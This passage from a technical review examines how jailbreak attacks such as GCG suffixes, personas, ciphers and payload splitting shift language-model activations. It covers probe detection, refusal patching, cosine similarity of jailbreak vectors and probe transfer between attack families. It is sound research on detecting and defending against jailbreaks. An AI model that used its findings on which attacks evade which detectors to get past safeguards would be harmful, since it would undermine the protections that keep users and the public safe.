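Larger probes did not reliably help. Making the probe sixteen times wider raised detection of the wrapped requests to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo3.

Doda then ran the same probes on the earlier tokens of the jailbreak prompts they had missed. In 35% to 55% of these prompts, depending on the model, he could find the original request word for word. All of the prompts where he found it scored above the threshold on at least one token of the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the final token.

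The control weakens the evidence that the harm signal was present and then faded. When each prompt was scored by its highest value at any token, the probe flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest question. On Llama, those questions had an average maximum of 0.998 as well. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so its scores at other tokens may mean little.

A model of how activations change over the user's text did better, catching 90% to 95% of the missed jailbreaks, with false alarms on 6% to 15% of XSTest questions. Doda did not test harmless requests in the same templates, so this model may partly be detecting the templates. He also did not record whether the attacks worked, so the jailbreaks that went undetected may not have succeeded.

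In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt's run into another's, to find where refusal begins. They paired harmful and harmless prompts that differed in a key word, such as asking how to make a bomb or a cake. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, three adjacent layers at a time, and recorded whether the model refused. They repeated this at every layer and token for 40 pairs, aligned on the word that differed, to map where patching causes refusal.

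Patching the harmful word itself caused refusal from the early layers on. Patching the next token had a negligible effect in early layers and the strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect weakened over later tokens and partly recovered at the final one. In a further test with 160 pairs, patching the token after the harmful word over three layers of Llama 3.2 3B caused refusal in more than 60% of cases, while patching the final token did so in only about 30%. When the patch covered six tokens, the final position did slightly better, probably because the prompts were so short that those six tokens included the earlier position.

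Hu and colleagues call the token after the harmful word the refusal onset. The experiment does not show that refusal in particular begins there, because a patch transfers everything in the activation, including the information that the prompt is about a bomb. The model could then compute refusal from that information at later tokens. In the bomb example, the onset is the question mark, which is also the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues would expect the model to represent harmfulness there, so the two sets of results may describe the same signal.

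The tracing used no jailbreaks, but Hu and colleagues also compared detectors on jailbreak prompts. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless questions in XSTest. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single harmful-minus-harmless direction at the last token detected 0.38% of GCG attacks. It detected only 13.27% of plain harmful requests, so the GCG suffixes do not fully explain its failure. The same method averaged over all tokens detected every GCG attack but only 31.73% of plain harmful requests. Its AUROC on XSTest was 0.49, about chance, so it was probably responding to something other than harm. A small neural network that kept layers and tokens separate detected 85.4% of GCG attacks and 98.3% of plain harmful requests. It worked on GCG attacks partly because, under causal attention, a suffix cannot change the activations at the request tokens before it.

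### How researchers choose a layer

The simplest approach is to fix a depth in advance, such as the middle layer. This prevents researchers from tuning the choice to the result, but the same relative depth may capture different stages of processing in different models. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates the last template token in the early layers of Llama 3, but only in the later layers of Llama 2.

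Another approach is to pick the layer where steering works best. Arditi and colleagues chose both the layer and the token position this way. With 32 layers and five closing template tokens, Llama 3 8B gave them 160 candidate vectors. The vector that best controls refusal does not necessarily come from the layer where the model first computes refusal. Their search covered only the closing template tokens, so it could not have selected the last instruction token.

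Researchers can instead choose the layer where a probe predicts the label most accurately. But the probe may rely on any difference between the labeled groups, including topic or wording, and the model may not use that information at all.

All of these searches become circular when researchers use the outcome they want to test to choose a reading point and then report that outcome on the same data. Suppose activations contain no information about whether an attack will succeed. A researcher tests a separate probe at each of the 384 combinations of layer and token in the earlier France example, using 50 successes and 50 failures. Each AUROC will vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the 384 results were independent, the best would average about 0.67, which looks like a modest but real effect. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the inflation is smaller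 in practice, but even 40 independent results would produce a best AUROC of about 0.63.

The choice of layer can bias a comparison between attacks toward either similarity or difference. With the same model and prompts, a researcher looking for a common mechanism could report the layer where jailbreak vectors are most similar, while another looking for distinct mechanisms could report the layer where probes transfer worst.

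The layer choice in *HARC* shows a subtler form of the problem. Chua and colleagues score each layer by

$$\big(1-|\cos(v_h,v_r)|\big)\big(1-|\cos(v'_h,v'_r)|\big)\,|\cos(v_h,v'_h)|\,|\cos(v_r,v'_r)|,$$

where v with subscripts h and r denotes the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt, and the primes mark those in the reply. The score uses no jailbreaks, so it cannot be tuned directly to the differences between attacks. But it favours layers where harmfulness and refusal are separate. When Chua and colleagues report that the same structure appears at the selected layer in five model families, part of that agreement comes from the selection. At layer 12 of Llama the four directions largely overlap.

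Held-out selection removes the inflation. Arditi and colleagues chose among their candidate vectors using 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions that were not used to compute them, and measured the effect of ablation on 100 harmful instructions from a separate benchmark. They also removed any overlap between the sets. For a claim about jailbreaks in general, the final test should include attack families that were not used to make the choice. New requests in a familiar template are not enough, because the chosen layer may suit that template. But held-out data do not correct a biased criterion, such as choosing the layer by how well steering works there.

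Measuring every layer and token position shows whether a result holds widely or only at the point a researcher reported. Chua and colleagues published the harmfulness signal at all layers. On Llama, DAN kept the signal from layer 12 to layer 28, PAIR drove it negative at nearly every layer, and CodeAttack kept it near zero throughout, so these differences do not depend on the choice of layer 27. Hu and colleagues varied the layers their detector used. On Qwen 2.5 7B, its AUROC on XSTest was about 0.94 with layers 8 to 18 or 12 to 22, but 0.86 with only layers 10 to 15.

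A map still contains hundreds of results, so its highest value is inflated, as in any other search. One remedy is to shuffle the success labels many times, recompute the whole map each time and record its maximum. The real peak should exceed nearly all of these maxima. The positions in a map must also correspond across prompts. Hu and colleagues could align theirs on a single word because the paired prompts were otherwise almost identical. A jailbreak can add hundreds of tokens or rewrite the request completely, so Kumar and Ahuja match tokens between the two prompts before patching. With a cipher or a free paraphrase, many tokens have no counterpart in the plain request, and only the closing template lines up exactly.

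## Difference vectors and cosine similarity

With a layer and a token position fixed, researchers can measure how each attack shifts the activations there and check whether the shifts point the same way. For an attack j and a set D of harmful requests, let j(q) be request q with the attack applied. The jailbreak vector at layer l is

$$v_j^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D}\Big[x^{(l)}\big(j(q)\big)-x^{(l)}(q)\Big],$$

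where x is the activation at the chosen token. An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so the vector is also a_j − p, the mean activation under the attack minus the mean for the plain requests. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is

$$\cos(v_i,v_j)=\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the two difference vectors, so it measures only the angle between them. One attack may shift activations ten times as far as another and still have a cosine similarity of 1 with it, so researchers should report the lengths too.

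### The comparison of 26 jailbreak types

Ball and colleagues collected 352 harmful requests and 26 jailbreak types, most of them from *Jailbroken*. They left out that collection's Base64 and letter-substitution ciphers, which best illustrate mismatched generalization, along with attacks that need a system prompt or several turns. They added Italian translation, two kinds of GCG suffix, payload splitting (which cuts the request into pieces and asks the model to reassemble them) and, for Llama models only, a combined attack.

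Ball and colleagues compared vectors by cosine similarity in four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each model, they kept the 12 to 14 types of attack that worked reasonably well. They computed each vector from 282 pairs of prompts, at the last instruction token of a middle layer (layer 16 in the 7B models, layer 20 in the larger ones).

Every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine in every model. The mean cosine ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 and was higher in the two larger models. In their 2024 preprint of 25 jailbreak types, Ball and colleagues reported cosines mainly between 0.4 and 0.6 and noted that prompts asking for a Wikipedia article were somewhat less similar to the rest. The jailbreak vectors also had moderately high negative cosines with the harmfulness direction, except in MPT.

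The 282 pairs are 80% of the 352 requests, so the vectors appear to average over successful and failed attempts. One of the weaker attacks, which demands a reply in JSON, a structured data format, succeeded on only 26% of requests on Vicuna 13B. If failed attempts are included, its vector would mostly reflect prompts that the model refused, and may represent the JSON instructions better than the jailbreak.

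### What a shared baseline contributes

All the difference vectors for a model subtract the same plain-request mean p, and this alone can make them similar. The derivation below covers an idealized case and is original to this report, not taken from Ball and colleagues.

Suppose that the plain mean and the attack means all lie around a common centre c, so that p = c + **b** and a_j = c + **s**_j. The deviation **b** has length b, every **s**_j has length s, and all these deviations point in unrelated directions. The centre cancels in the subtraction, which leaves v_j = **s**_j − **b**, and

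$$v_i\cdot v_j=\mathbf{s}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}_j-\mathbf{s}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{s}_j\cdot\mathbf{b}+b^2 .$$

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the first three terms are close to zero and b² remains. Each vector has squared length b² + s². The expected cosine is therefore

$$\cos(v_i,v_j)\approx\frac{b^2}{b^2+s^2},$$

which is 0.5 when b equals s. For example, place the centre at the origin, the plain mean at (1, 0, 0) and the attack means at (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Seen from the centre the attacks are perpendicular, but their jailbreak vectors are (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. To produce the averages that Ball and colleagues found, b would have to be between 0.98 and 1.39 times s.

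The similarity is still real, because the vectors share the component −**b**, which points away from the plain requests. A common jailbreak mechanism would produce such a component, but so would anything else that sets plain requests apart. Plain requests are short and contain one question or command. Most attacks add text, extra instructions or a second task, and any of these could move activations in a common direction whether or not the model complies.

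### Controls with the same baseline

The Italian control vector subtracts the same baseline as the jailbreak vectors, so it can help show what their shared component represents. As a jailbreak, translation into Italian succeeded on only 3.7% of requests in Vicuna 13B and 0.6% in Qwen. Ball and colleagues also built a happiness vector with a different baseline, using 203 pairs of sad and happy statements. The jailbreak vectors were less similar to the Italian vector than to one another, and even less similar to the happiness vector.

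The Italian result is evidence that the baseline does not fully explain the similarity between attack vectors. If it did, and all the deviations had the same length, the Italian vector would be as similar to an attack vector as two attack vectors are to each other. It was less similar, so the attacks seem to share something that translation lacks.

However, the artefact can produce the same ordering if the lengths differ. When two deviations have lengths s_i and s_j, the expected cosine becomes

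$$\frac{b^2}{\sqrt{(b^2+s_i^2)(b^2+s_j^2)}}.$$

If b and the attack deviations are 1, and the deviation for translation into Italian is 2, then two attack vectors have a cosine of 0.5, and an attack vector and the Italian vector have a cosine of 0.32. An attack vector and the happiness vector have a cosine of about 0 because they share no baseline. Ball and colleagues observed the same order, which this calculation produces without assuming any jailbreak mechanism.

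Translation also differs from the attacks in ways unrelated to jailbreaking. It leaves the request at about its original length and adds no instructions, so it may not shift activations along −**b** at all. In MPT, where the gap between the Italian vector and the attacks was smallest, translation succeeded on 22% of requests, so it is a poor example of a failed attack in that model.

Three of the 26 types are closer controls because they nearly copy working attacks but reverse or weaken the crucial instruction. The table gives the attack success rates on Vicuna 13B.

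| Working attack | ASR (%) | Near copy | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids apologies, disclaimers and common refusal words | 83.5 | Invites apologies and disclaimers | 4.8 |
| Hides the request among unrelated writing tasks | 79.3 | Tells the model to ignore the unrelated task | 6.8 |
| Dictates a gleeful opening sentence | 66.5 | Dictates "Hello!" as the opening | 8.0 |

If a near copy's vector is as similar to the other attacks' vectors as the original's is, the similarity probably comes from the prompt format. If it is much less similar, that is better evidence than the Italian control that the attacks share a component tied to success. Putting harmless requests in the same wrappers would also test the effect of format.

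### Subtracting something else

Another response to the shared baseline is to remove it by centring, which means subtracting the average of the attack means instead of the plain mean. For k attacks with unrelated deviations of length s, two centred vectors have a dot product of −s²/k and each has a squared length of s²(1 − 1/k). Their cosine is

$$\frac{-1/k}{1-1/k}=-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

With 13 attacks this is about −0.08. With two attacks it is always −1, since each lies opposite the other across their midpoint.

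Centring subtracts everything the attacks have in common, including any genuine common shift, so it can't show whether they share a mechanism. The centred vectors of k attacks must add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is exactly −1/(k − 1), even when the attacks are closely related. Only differences from that average are informative. For example, two role-play attacks with a centred cosine of 0.5 are more alike than the average pair in the set.

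In the 2024 preprint, Ball and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the activation differences for individual prompts. The differences formed a cluster for each jailbreak type, even for GCG, where every request has its own unreadable suffix. In the Vicuna models, style attacks lay near one another, as did evil personas and fictional framings. These separate clusters are compatible with uniformly positive cosines, because PCA centres the data first, which removes the shift that all types share.

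In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which are often easier to jailbreak when an image accompanies a harmful request. They defined a jailbreak direction as the mean activation on harmful inputs that the model answered minus the mean on harmful inputs that it refused. They then projected the activation shift caused by adding an image onto this direction. Dividing the projection by the length of the shift gives the cosine similarity between the shift and the jailbreak direction.

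In middle and deep layers, successful jailbreaks had larger projections onto the direction than refused inputs, while harmless inputs stayed near zero. The direction was computed from one of the datasets used to measure these projections, so part of the separation on that dataset results from how the direction was constructed. The separation also appeared in a group of adversarial attacks that came mostly from outside that dataset.

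For text jailbreaks, researchers could compute such a vector within each family by subtracting the family's failures from its successes. The wrapper would then largely cancel, and different families would no longer share a baseline. But attacks tend to succeed on milder requests. If the same mild requests succeed under every attack, the vectors will share a component that reflects the requests' topics. Matching successes and failures by topic would reduce this component.

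### Projecting out the harmfulness direction

A common component may have a known source, such as a loss of perceived harmfulness. Ball and colleagues tested for this by projecting the harmfulness direction out of each jailbreak vector, the same operation that directional ablation applies to activations. The similarities between the resulting residual vectors were only slightly lower than before. To see what this implies, let two jailbreak vectors have cosine ρ with each other and cosines α and β with the harmfulness direction. After projection their cosine is

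$$\frac{\rho-\alpha\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)(1-\beta^2)}}.$$

Suppose two jailbreak vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each other and −0.6 with the harmfulness direction. Removing the harmfulness component from both lowers their similarity to (0.6 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.375. If their cosines with harmfulness were −0.4 instead, the similarity would fall only to 0.52, so a small drop doesn't rule out that the vectors noticeably oppose harmfulness. For harmfulness to explain all of the similarity, each vector would need a cosine of about −0.77 with it.

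The similarity that remains after projection may still come from harmfulness. Ball and colleagues caution that they obtained their direction from a single contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, which may not capture everything the model represents about harm. For example, two attacks might share only a loss of harmfulness, with cosines of −0.77 to the true harmfulness direction and 0.6 to each other. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.77 with the true one, each attack has a cosine of only −0.6 with the estimate, and projecting out the estimate again leaves a cosine of 0.375 between the attacks. These numbers match the first example, but here harmfulness accounts for all of the similarity.

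Removing a component can also change behaviour substantially even when it lowers cosine similarity only slightly. In Ball and colleagues' steering experiments, subtracting the residual vectors restored refusal much less often than subtracting the original vectors in every model except MPT.

### How large a cosine can arise by chance

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of earlier work on the geometry of concepts, explains why random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 would be 32 standard deviations above the mean and would almost never occur by chance. But this calculation assumes that the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction.

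Activations are typically anisotropic, meaning that they are unevenly spread across directions. In one form of anisotropy, all activations share a large mean and so lie in a narrow cone. If this mean is three times as long as the deviations from it, two unrelated activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Ball and colleagues suggested the cone as a possible explanation of their results and ran the Italian and happiness controls partly to check this. Subtracting one mean activation from another cancels any component common to all prompts, so the cone by itself shouldn't make jailbreak vectors similar.

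Subtracting activations doesn't remove uneven variation around their mean. If one direction accounts for half of the variance and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 4,095, the standard deviation of the cosine between normally distributed vectors rises from 0.016 to about 0.34. Two unrelated prompt changes would then often have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5, because both would move activations mainly along that one direction.

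A single coordinate can have the same effect. If two vectors both have the value 50 in one coordinate and values of magnitude about 1 with unrelated signs in the other 4,095, their cosine is about 2,500/(2,500 + 4,095), or 0.38. Without that coordinate, it drops to nearly zero. Because the cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, researchers can easily check for this by listing the largest terms. They can also recompute the cosine after leaving out a few coordinates, or after dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation across ordinary prompts.

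Sampling noise can raise the cosine between two jailbreak vectors, because errors in the plain mean enter both. It usually lowers a cosine, because random errors in two vectors point in different directions. If two attacks had no systematic effect and the three means carried independent errors of equal size, the earlier formula would apply with b equal to s, giving an expected cosine of 0.5 between two vectors that consist entirely of noise. Using the same requests for every attack makes the errors smaller, because much of what is specific to a request cancels in the subtraction, but it doesn't make them independent across attacks.

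Split-half reliability measures the noise. Researchers divide the requests at random into two halves, compute an attack's vector from each half and take the cosine between the two, which is close to 1 if the vector is stable. Comparing attack A from one half with attack B from the other removes the shared errors as well. An estimate of the cosine without noise is

$$\frac{\cos(v_A^{(1)},v_B^{(2)})}{\sqrt{\cos(v_A^{(1)},v_A^{(2)})\,\cos(v_B^{(1)},v_B^{(2)})}},$$

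where the superscripts mark the halves. If each attack agrees with itself at 0.8 and the two attacks agree at 0.4, the estimate is 0.5. Averaging over many random splits makes it steadier. With 282 pairs, each half would have 141 requests.

High split-half reliability shows that a vector would be similar for other requests in the same wrapper, but not necessarily for other wrappers in the same family. AIM, for example, is a single role-play prompt, and its vector could be very stable across requests but unrepresentative of role-play prompts in general. To measure how well a vector generalizes across a family, researchers need several templates per family and should split the templates as well as the requests.

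### Null distributions

A null distribution is the range of cosines to expect if the claim under test is false. The weakest null comes from shuffling the labels "plain" and "jailbroken" within each request and recomputing the vectors. Any wrapper that consistently changes activations will produce cosines above this range, even if it doesn't jailbreak the model. A slightly better null uses differences between the means of random groups of ordinary prompts. These differences are concentrated in the same directions as other activations, so the null accounts for anisotropy, but not for the shared baseline or the format of jailbreak prompts.

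The claim that working attacks share a mechanism should be tested against a null of prompt changes that share the baseline and resemble the attacks but fail. Seven of the types that Ball and colleagues tested on Vicuna 13B, including the Italian prompts and the three near copies in the table, succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests. Their similarities to the working attacks would form a small null distribution. With seven controls, the smallest possible p-value for a single attack is 1/8, and at least 19 controls are needed to reach 0.05.

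A different permutation test can check whether attacks resemble others of their own family. The test statistic is the average cosine within families minus the average between families. Researchers shuffle the family labels among the attacks, recompute the statistic each time and count how often it matches or exceeds the real value. They must shuffle labels among attacks, not among individual cosines, because the cosines aren't independent. For example, thirteen vectors produce 78 cosines, and one unusual vector affects twelve of them. Small families limit the test. Two families of four attacks each can be divided in only 35 distinct ways, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.03.

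### Whether the angle itself has meaning

All of these tests accept the ordinary, Euclidean angle between vectors as a measure of similarity. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that nothing in a model's training objective picks out this angle. At the end of the network, the model has a vector λ(x) for the context and a vector γ(y) for each possible next token y, and it assigns probabilities by

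$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\big).$$

Multiplying every token vector γ by an invertible matrix A and every context vector λ by the inverse of A's transpose preserves every product λᵀγ, and so every probability, but it can change the angles between vectors. For example, the context shifts (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Tripling the first coordinate of every context vector and dividing the first coordinate of every token vector by three leaves the model's probabilities the same, but the shifts become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

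*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same invariance. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the claim that models represent concepts as directions is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Using cosine similarity is a substantive choice because it treats rotated copies of a space as the same and stretched copies as different.

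Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles, so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. The language of a text and the sex of the person it describes are an example. Under further assumptions they arrive at a formula that uses the covariance of the token vectors, Cov(γ). For two token directions g and g′ the product is gᵀCov(γ)⁻¹g′, and the matching product for two context shifts u and v is

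$$\langle u,v\rangle = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,v .$$

Each shift raises the scores of some next tokens and lowers others. The cosine computed from this product is the correlation between two shifts' score changes across the vocabulary. Two jailbreak vectors at the final layer would count as similar if they pushed the model towards the same words. Park and colleagues' principle rules out most products, but they acknowledge that it doesn't determine a unique one.

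The objection applies less directly to middle layers, where most jailbreak studies take their vectors. Llama-type models rescale each activation by its length before every attention and MLP step. Later weights can compensate for a rotation of the space, which preserves lengths, but generally not for a stretch. Angles therefore can't be changed as freely as at the output without changing the model's behaviour. The Euclidean angle may still not track anything the model uses.

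There is some evidence that standard cosine similarity often reflects whether concepts are related. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use a simplified model of next-token prediction to show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can favour solutions in which unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular in the ordinary Euclidean sense. In Llama 2, they found that differences between token vectors lined up for the same concept and were almost perpendicular for different ones. They also warn that abstract concepts may not fit on a single line, in which case the standard cosine may be a poor measure.

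For token vectors, the alternative inner product amounts to whitening, which rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. Words for joy scattered around zero on an axis for sadness, where one would expect negative values. Members of categories filled with random words also scattered around zero, and even untrained token vectors showed the same geometry. A cosine near zero after whitening is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

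Cosine similarities between jailbreak vectors also need careful interpretation when researchers whiten the vectors using the covariance of the activations. If the cosine is still high after whitening, a few dominant directions are unlikely to explain it. A low cosine may only mean that whitening has amplified noise in directions where activations barely vary. Under any inner product, a low cosine doesn't rule out shared effects, since vectors that point in different directions can affect refusal in similar ways.

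### Families that one vector describes poorly

A mean vector can also misrepresent its own family. Suppose half of the role-play prompts shift activations by (1, 2) and the other half by (1, −2). The mean is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the mean of any other family that points in the positive direction along the first axis. But each individual shift has a squared length of 5, and the mean accounts for only a fifth of that. Researchers can compute this share by dividing the squared length of the mean by the average squared length of the individual shifts. When the share is low, a cosine between means leaves out most of how the attacks shift activations.

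One remedy is to describe each family by several directions that together span a subspace. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, did this for six families, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, while developing a defence that trains on simulated jailbreak activations. For each family they applied PCA to the activations on real jailbreaks and kept the top ten components. If the columns of B are these components, scaled to length one, then P = BBᵀ projects any activation h onto the family's subspace. The projection energy is the share of h's squared length that lies inside it:

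$$\frac{\lVert P h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

Chen and colleagues averaged this measure over the 20 simulated activations that scored highest for each family. The average rose during training as the defence improved, which they offer as an aid to interpretation, not as causal proof. They used the measure to compare simulated activations with real attacks, but it could also compare two families by computing how much of the energy of the shifts caused by family A lies in the subspace of family B.

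The result depends on the order of comparison. If A's shifts all lie along one axis, and B's split their energy equally between that axis and a second, B's subspace contains all of A's energy but A's contains only half of B's. This asymmetry can be informative, for instance if one family shifts activations along all of another's directions and along additional ones.

Principal angles compare two subspaces symmetrically. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. For orthonormal bases B_A and B_B, the singular values of B_AᵀB_B are the cosines of these angles. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular have principal cosines of 1 and 0. The average of these cosines, 0.5, would indicate partial similarity without showing that the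 planes share an axis.

Chance similarity is higher for subspaces than for single vectors, because the first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. For two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest principal cosine is about 0.09, while the typical cosine between two random vectors is 0.016. Anisotropy in the activations raises the chance level much further. Subspaces from failed attacks can provide a floor for the comparison, and subspaces from two halves of the same attack family can provide a ceiling.

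The choice of data for the PCA matters as much as the formula. Raw activations vary mostly with the topic of the request, so two families tested on the same requests may have overlapping subspaces simply because the topics are the same. Taking differences between jailbroken and plain versions removes much of this variation. If PCA then centres the differences, it also removes the family's mean shift, leaving only the variation between prompts. Researchers can keep the mean shift by skipping this step. Subspaces also have no sign, so an attack that lowers perceived harmfulness and one that raises it could span the same line, with a principal cosine of 1, even when their jailbreak vectors have a cosine of −1.

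## Probe transfer between attack families

Two jailbreak vectors can point in the same direction even if neither predicts which individual attempts will succeed. Probe transfer tests prediction directly. Kirch and colleagues' main evidence for distinct mechanisms is that probes predict success poorly on attacks they weren't trained on.

### From labelled prompts to a transfer matrix

The researcher first gives every prompt a label, such as whether the attempt succeeded, and records its activation x at a fixed layer and token. The next step is to divide the requests into a training group and a test group, so that no request appears in both. A linear probe then computes a score

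$$s(x) = w^{\top}x + b$$

and predicts "yes" when s is above zero. Training chooses w and b. Training on each family in turn and testing on every family fills a matrix, shown here with invented AUROC values.

| Trained on | Tested on role-play | Tested on suffixes | Tested on ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Suffixes | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Ciphers | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

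The diagonal of the matrix shows how well each probe scores on the family it was trained on. On suffixes, the role-play probe scores close to the suffix probe's 0.88. On ciphers it scores only 0.52, but even the cipher probe reaches only 0.65, so there was little signal to transfer. The matrix need not be symmetric, because a probe trained on role-play may learn several signals, including the one that matters for suffixes, while a probe trained on suffixes learns only that one.

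Leave-one-attack-out testing trains a probe on every attack except one and tests it on the one left out. This makes the training data more varied, but each test gives a single score that doesn't show which training attacks helped. Leave-one-dataset-out testing uses the same procedure but leaves out one of the datasets that the prompts come from.

How well a probe appears to transfer depends on how much the researcher leaves out of the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts and tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. The probes classified 71.1% of these prompts correctly when he held out one collection at a time, but 44.6% when he held out both. Training on a similar dataset can therefore make a probe look more general than it is.

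### Three different labels

Studies train probes on at least three labels, and often describe all of them as detecting jailbreaks.

| Label | Cases the probe separates | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | harmful requests from harmless ones | the topic and intent of the request |
| Jailbroken or ordinary | attack prompts from everyday prompts | the wrapper's wording, length and style, and often harmfulness too |
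| Successful or failed | attacks that worked from attacks that did not | whatever accompanies compliance in that model |

The success label is the most directly relevant to mechanism. Successful and failed examples are both attacks applied to harmful requests, so a probe can't predict success just by recognizing an attack. The label also depends on the model, since the same prompt may succeed on one model and fail on another. The other two labels describe the prompt, so they are the same for every model.

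A probe that works for one label can fail on another. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, trained a score to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using attention weights instead of residual stream activations. The score separated wrapped prompts with an AUROC of 0.803. They then tested whether it could predict which of 100 wrapped harmful requests Llama 3.1 8B would answer. The model answered 27, and the AUROC was 0.220 because the successful attacks mostly had lower harmfulness scores than the failures. Plain harmful requests showed the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.128, so the wrappers did not create it. Milder requests may look less harmful and also be refused less often.

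### Thirty-five attacks and ten held-out tests

Kirch and colleagues used attack success as the label. They applied 35 attack methods, including personas, GCG suffixes and ciphers, to 300 harmful requests and added the 300 unmodified requests, for a total of 10,800 prompts. They ran the prompts on five models and labeled each answer with an automated classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, so any errors the classifier made carried over into the labels.

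The probes took as input the activation at the final prompt token, averaged over all layers. One probe was linear (a logistic regression) and two were non-linear (a network with a single hidden layer of eight units, and a two-layer transformer). Kirch and colleagues balanced the data so that half the prompts were successes, then trained the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, with every attack type in both sets.

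| Model | Median ASR over attacks (%) | Highest ASR (%) | Accuracy on familiar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4 | 35 | at least 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 40 | over 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 14 | over 80% |
| Ministral 8B | 26 | over 90 | over 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | over 60 | at least 70% |

The leave-one-attack-out test used the ten most successful attacks and held out each in turn. The probes' accuracy on the held-out attack was often worse than random guessing. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and only a small share of the probes exceeded 80%. Non-linear probes also transferred poorly.

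Ministral was the exception, with consistently higher held-out accuracy for all three kinds of probe. Kirch and colleagues describe it as lacking safety fine-tuning. If so, attacks have less refusal to overcome, and the probes may have learned a more general condition for a harmful answer. But attacks also succeeded far more often on Ministral, so the probes had many more distinct successes to learn from. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

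Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models and found that the non-linear probes changed compliance more than the linear ones. They acknowledge that a universal feature could exist in a form their probes cannot detect.

The probes did poorly on the held-out test even though it was easy in two respects. The same 300 requests appear under every attack, so a probe could have learned which requests tend to succeed. Some attacks also have near copies in the collection, such as two that ask for a Wikipedia article, one with a title and one without.

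### High separation in other studies

Studies that use other labels report much better results. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compressed the activations of eight models into 20 features per prompt and trained classifiers to tell jailbreaks from benign prompts. The classifiers separated the two well in every model, often from early layers. But the models included GPT-J, a base model without refusal training, so the separation can't depend on how a jailbreak defeats refusal. Most of the attacks were personas and similar instructions, and no attack family was held out of training. Kadali and Papalexakis also caution that high separation at a layer does not show that the layer causes jailbreaks.

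*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.941 on Llama 3.1 8B without training a classifier. It uses a score that tracks trends in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at an intermediate layer. Each of its six main comparisons is between benign prompts from one dataset and prompts from another, so anything that distinguishes the datasets can raise the AUROC.

Fomin measured how much such differences can inflate results. He combined 18 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, benign prompts and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that a model processes. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test data both included prompts from every dataset, but 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. Several datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could predict their labels by recognizing the dataset.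 A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contained malicious prompts. For each of those nine, they ranked the malicious prompts against a shared pool of benign ones. The table gives results for five of the nine. Detection is the percentage of malicious prompts that the probe catches when its cut-off is set to flag 1% of benign prompts.

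| Held-out dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC, detection | Qwen 3.5 9B: AUROC, detection | Gemma 4 12B: AUROC, detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 0.917, 18.0% | 0.954, 12.4% | 0.960, 7.8% |
| Yanismiraoui (multilingual jailbreaks) | 0.892, 15.9% | 0.913, 15.2% | 0.925, 17.9% |
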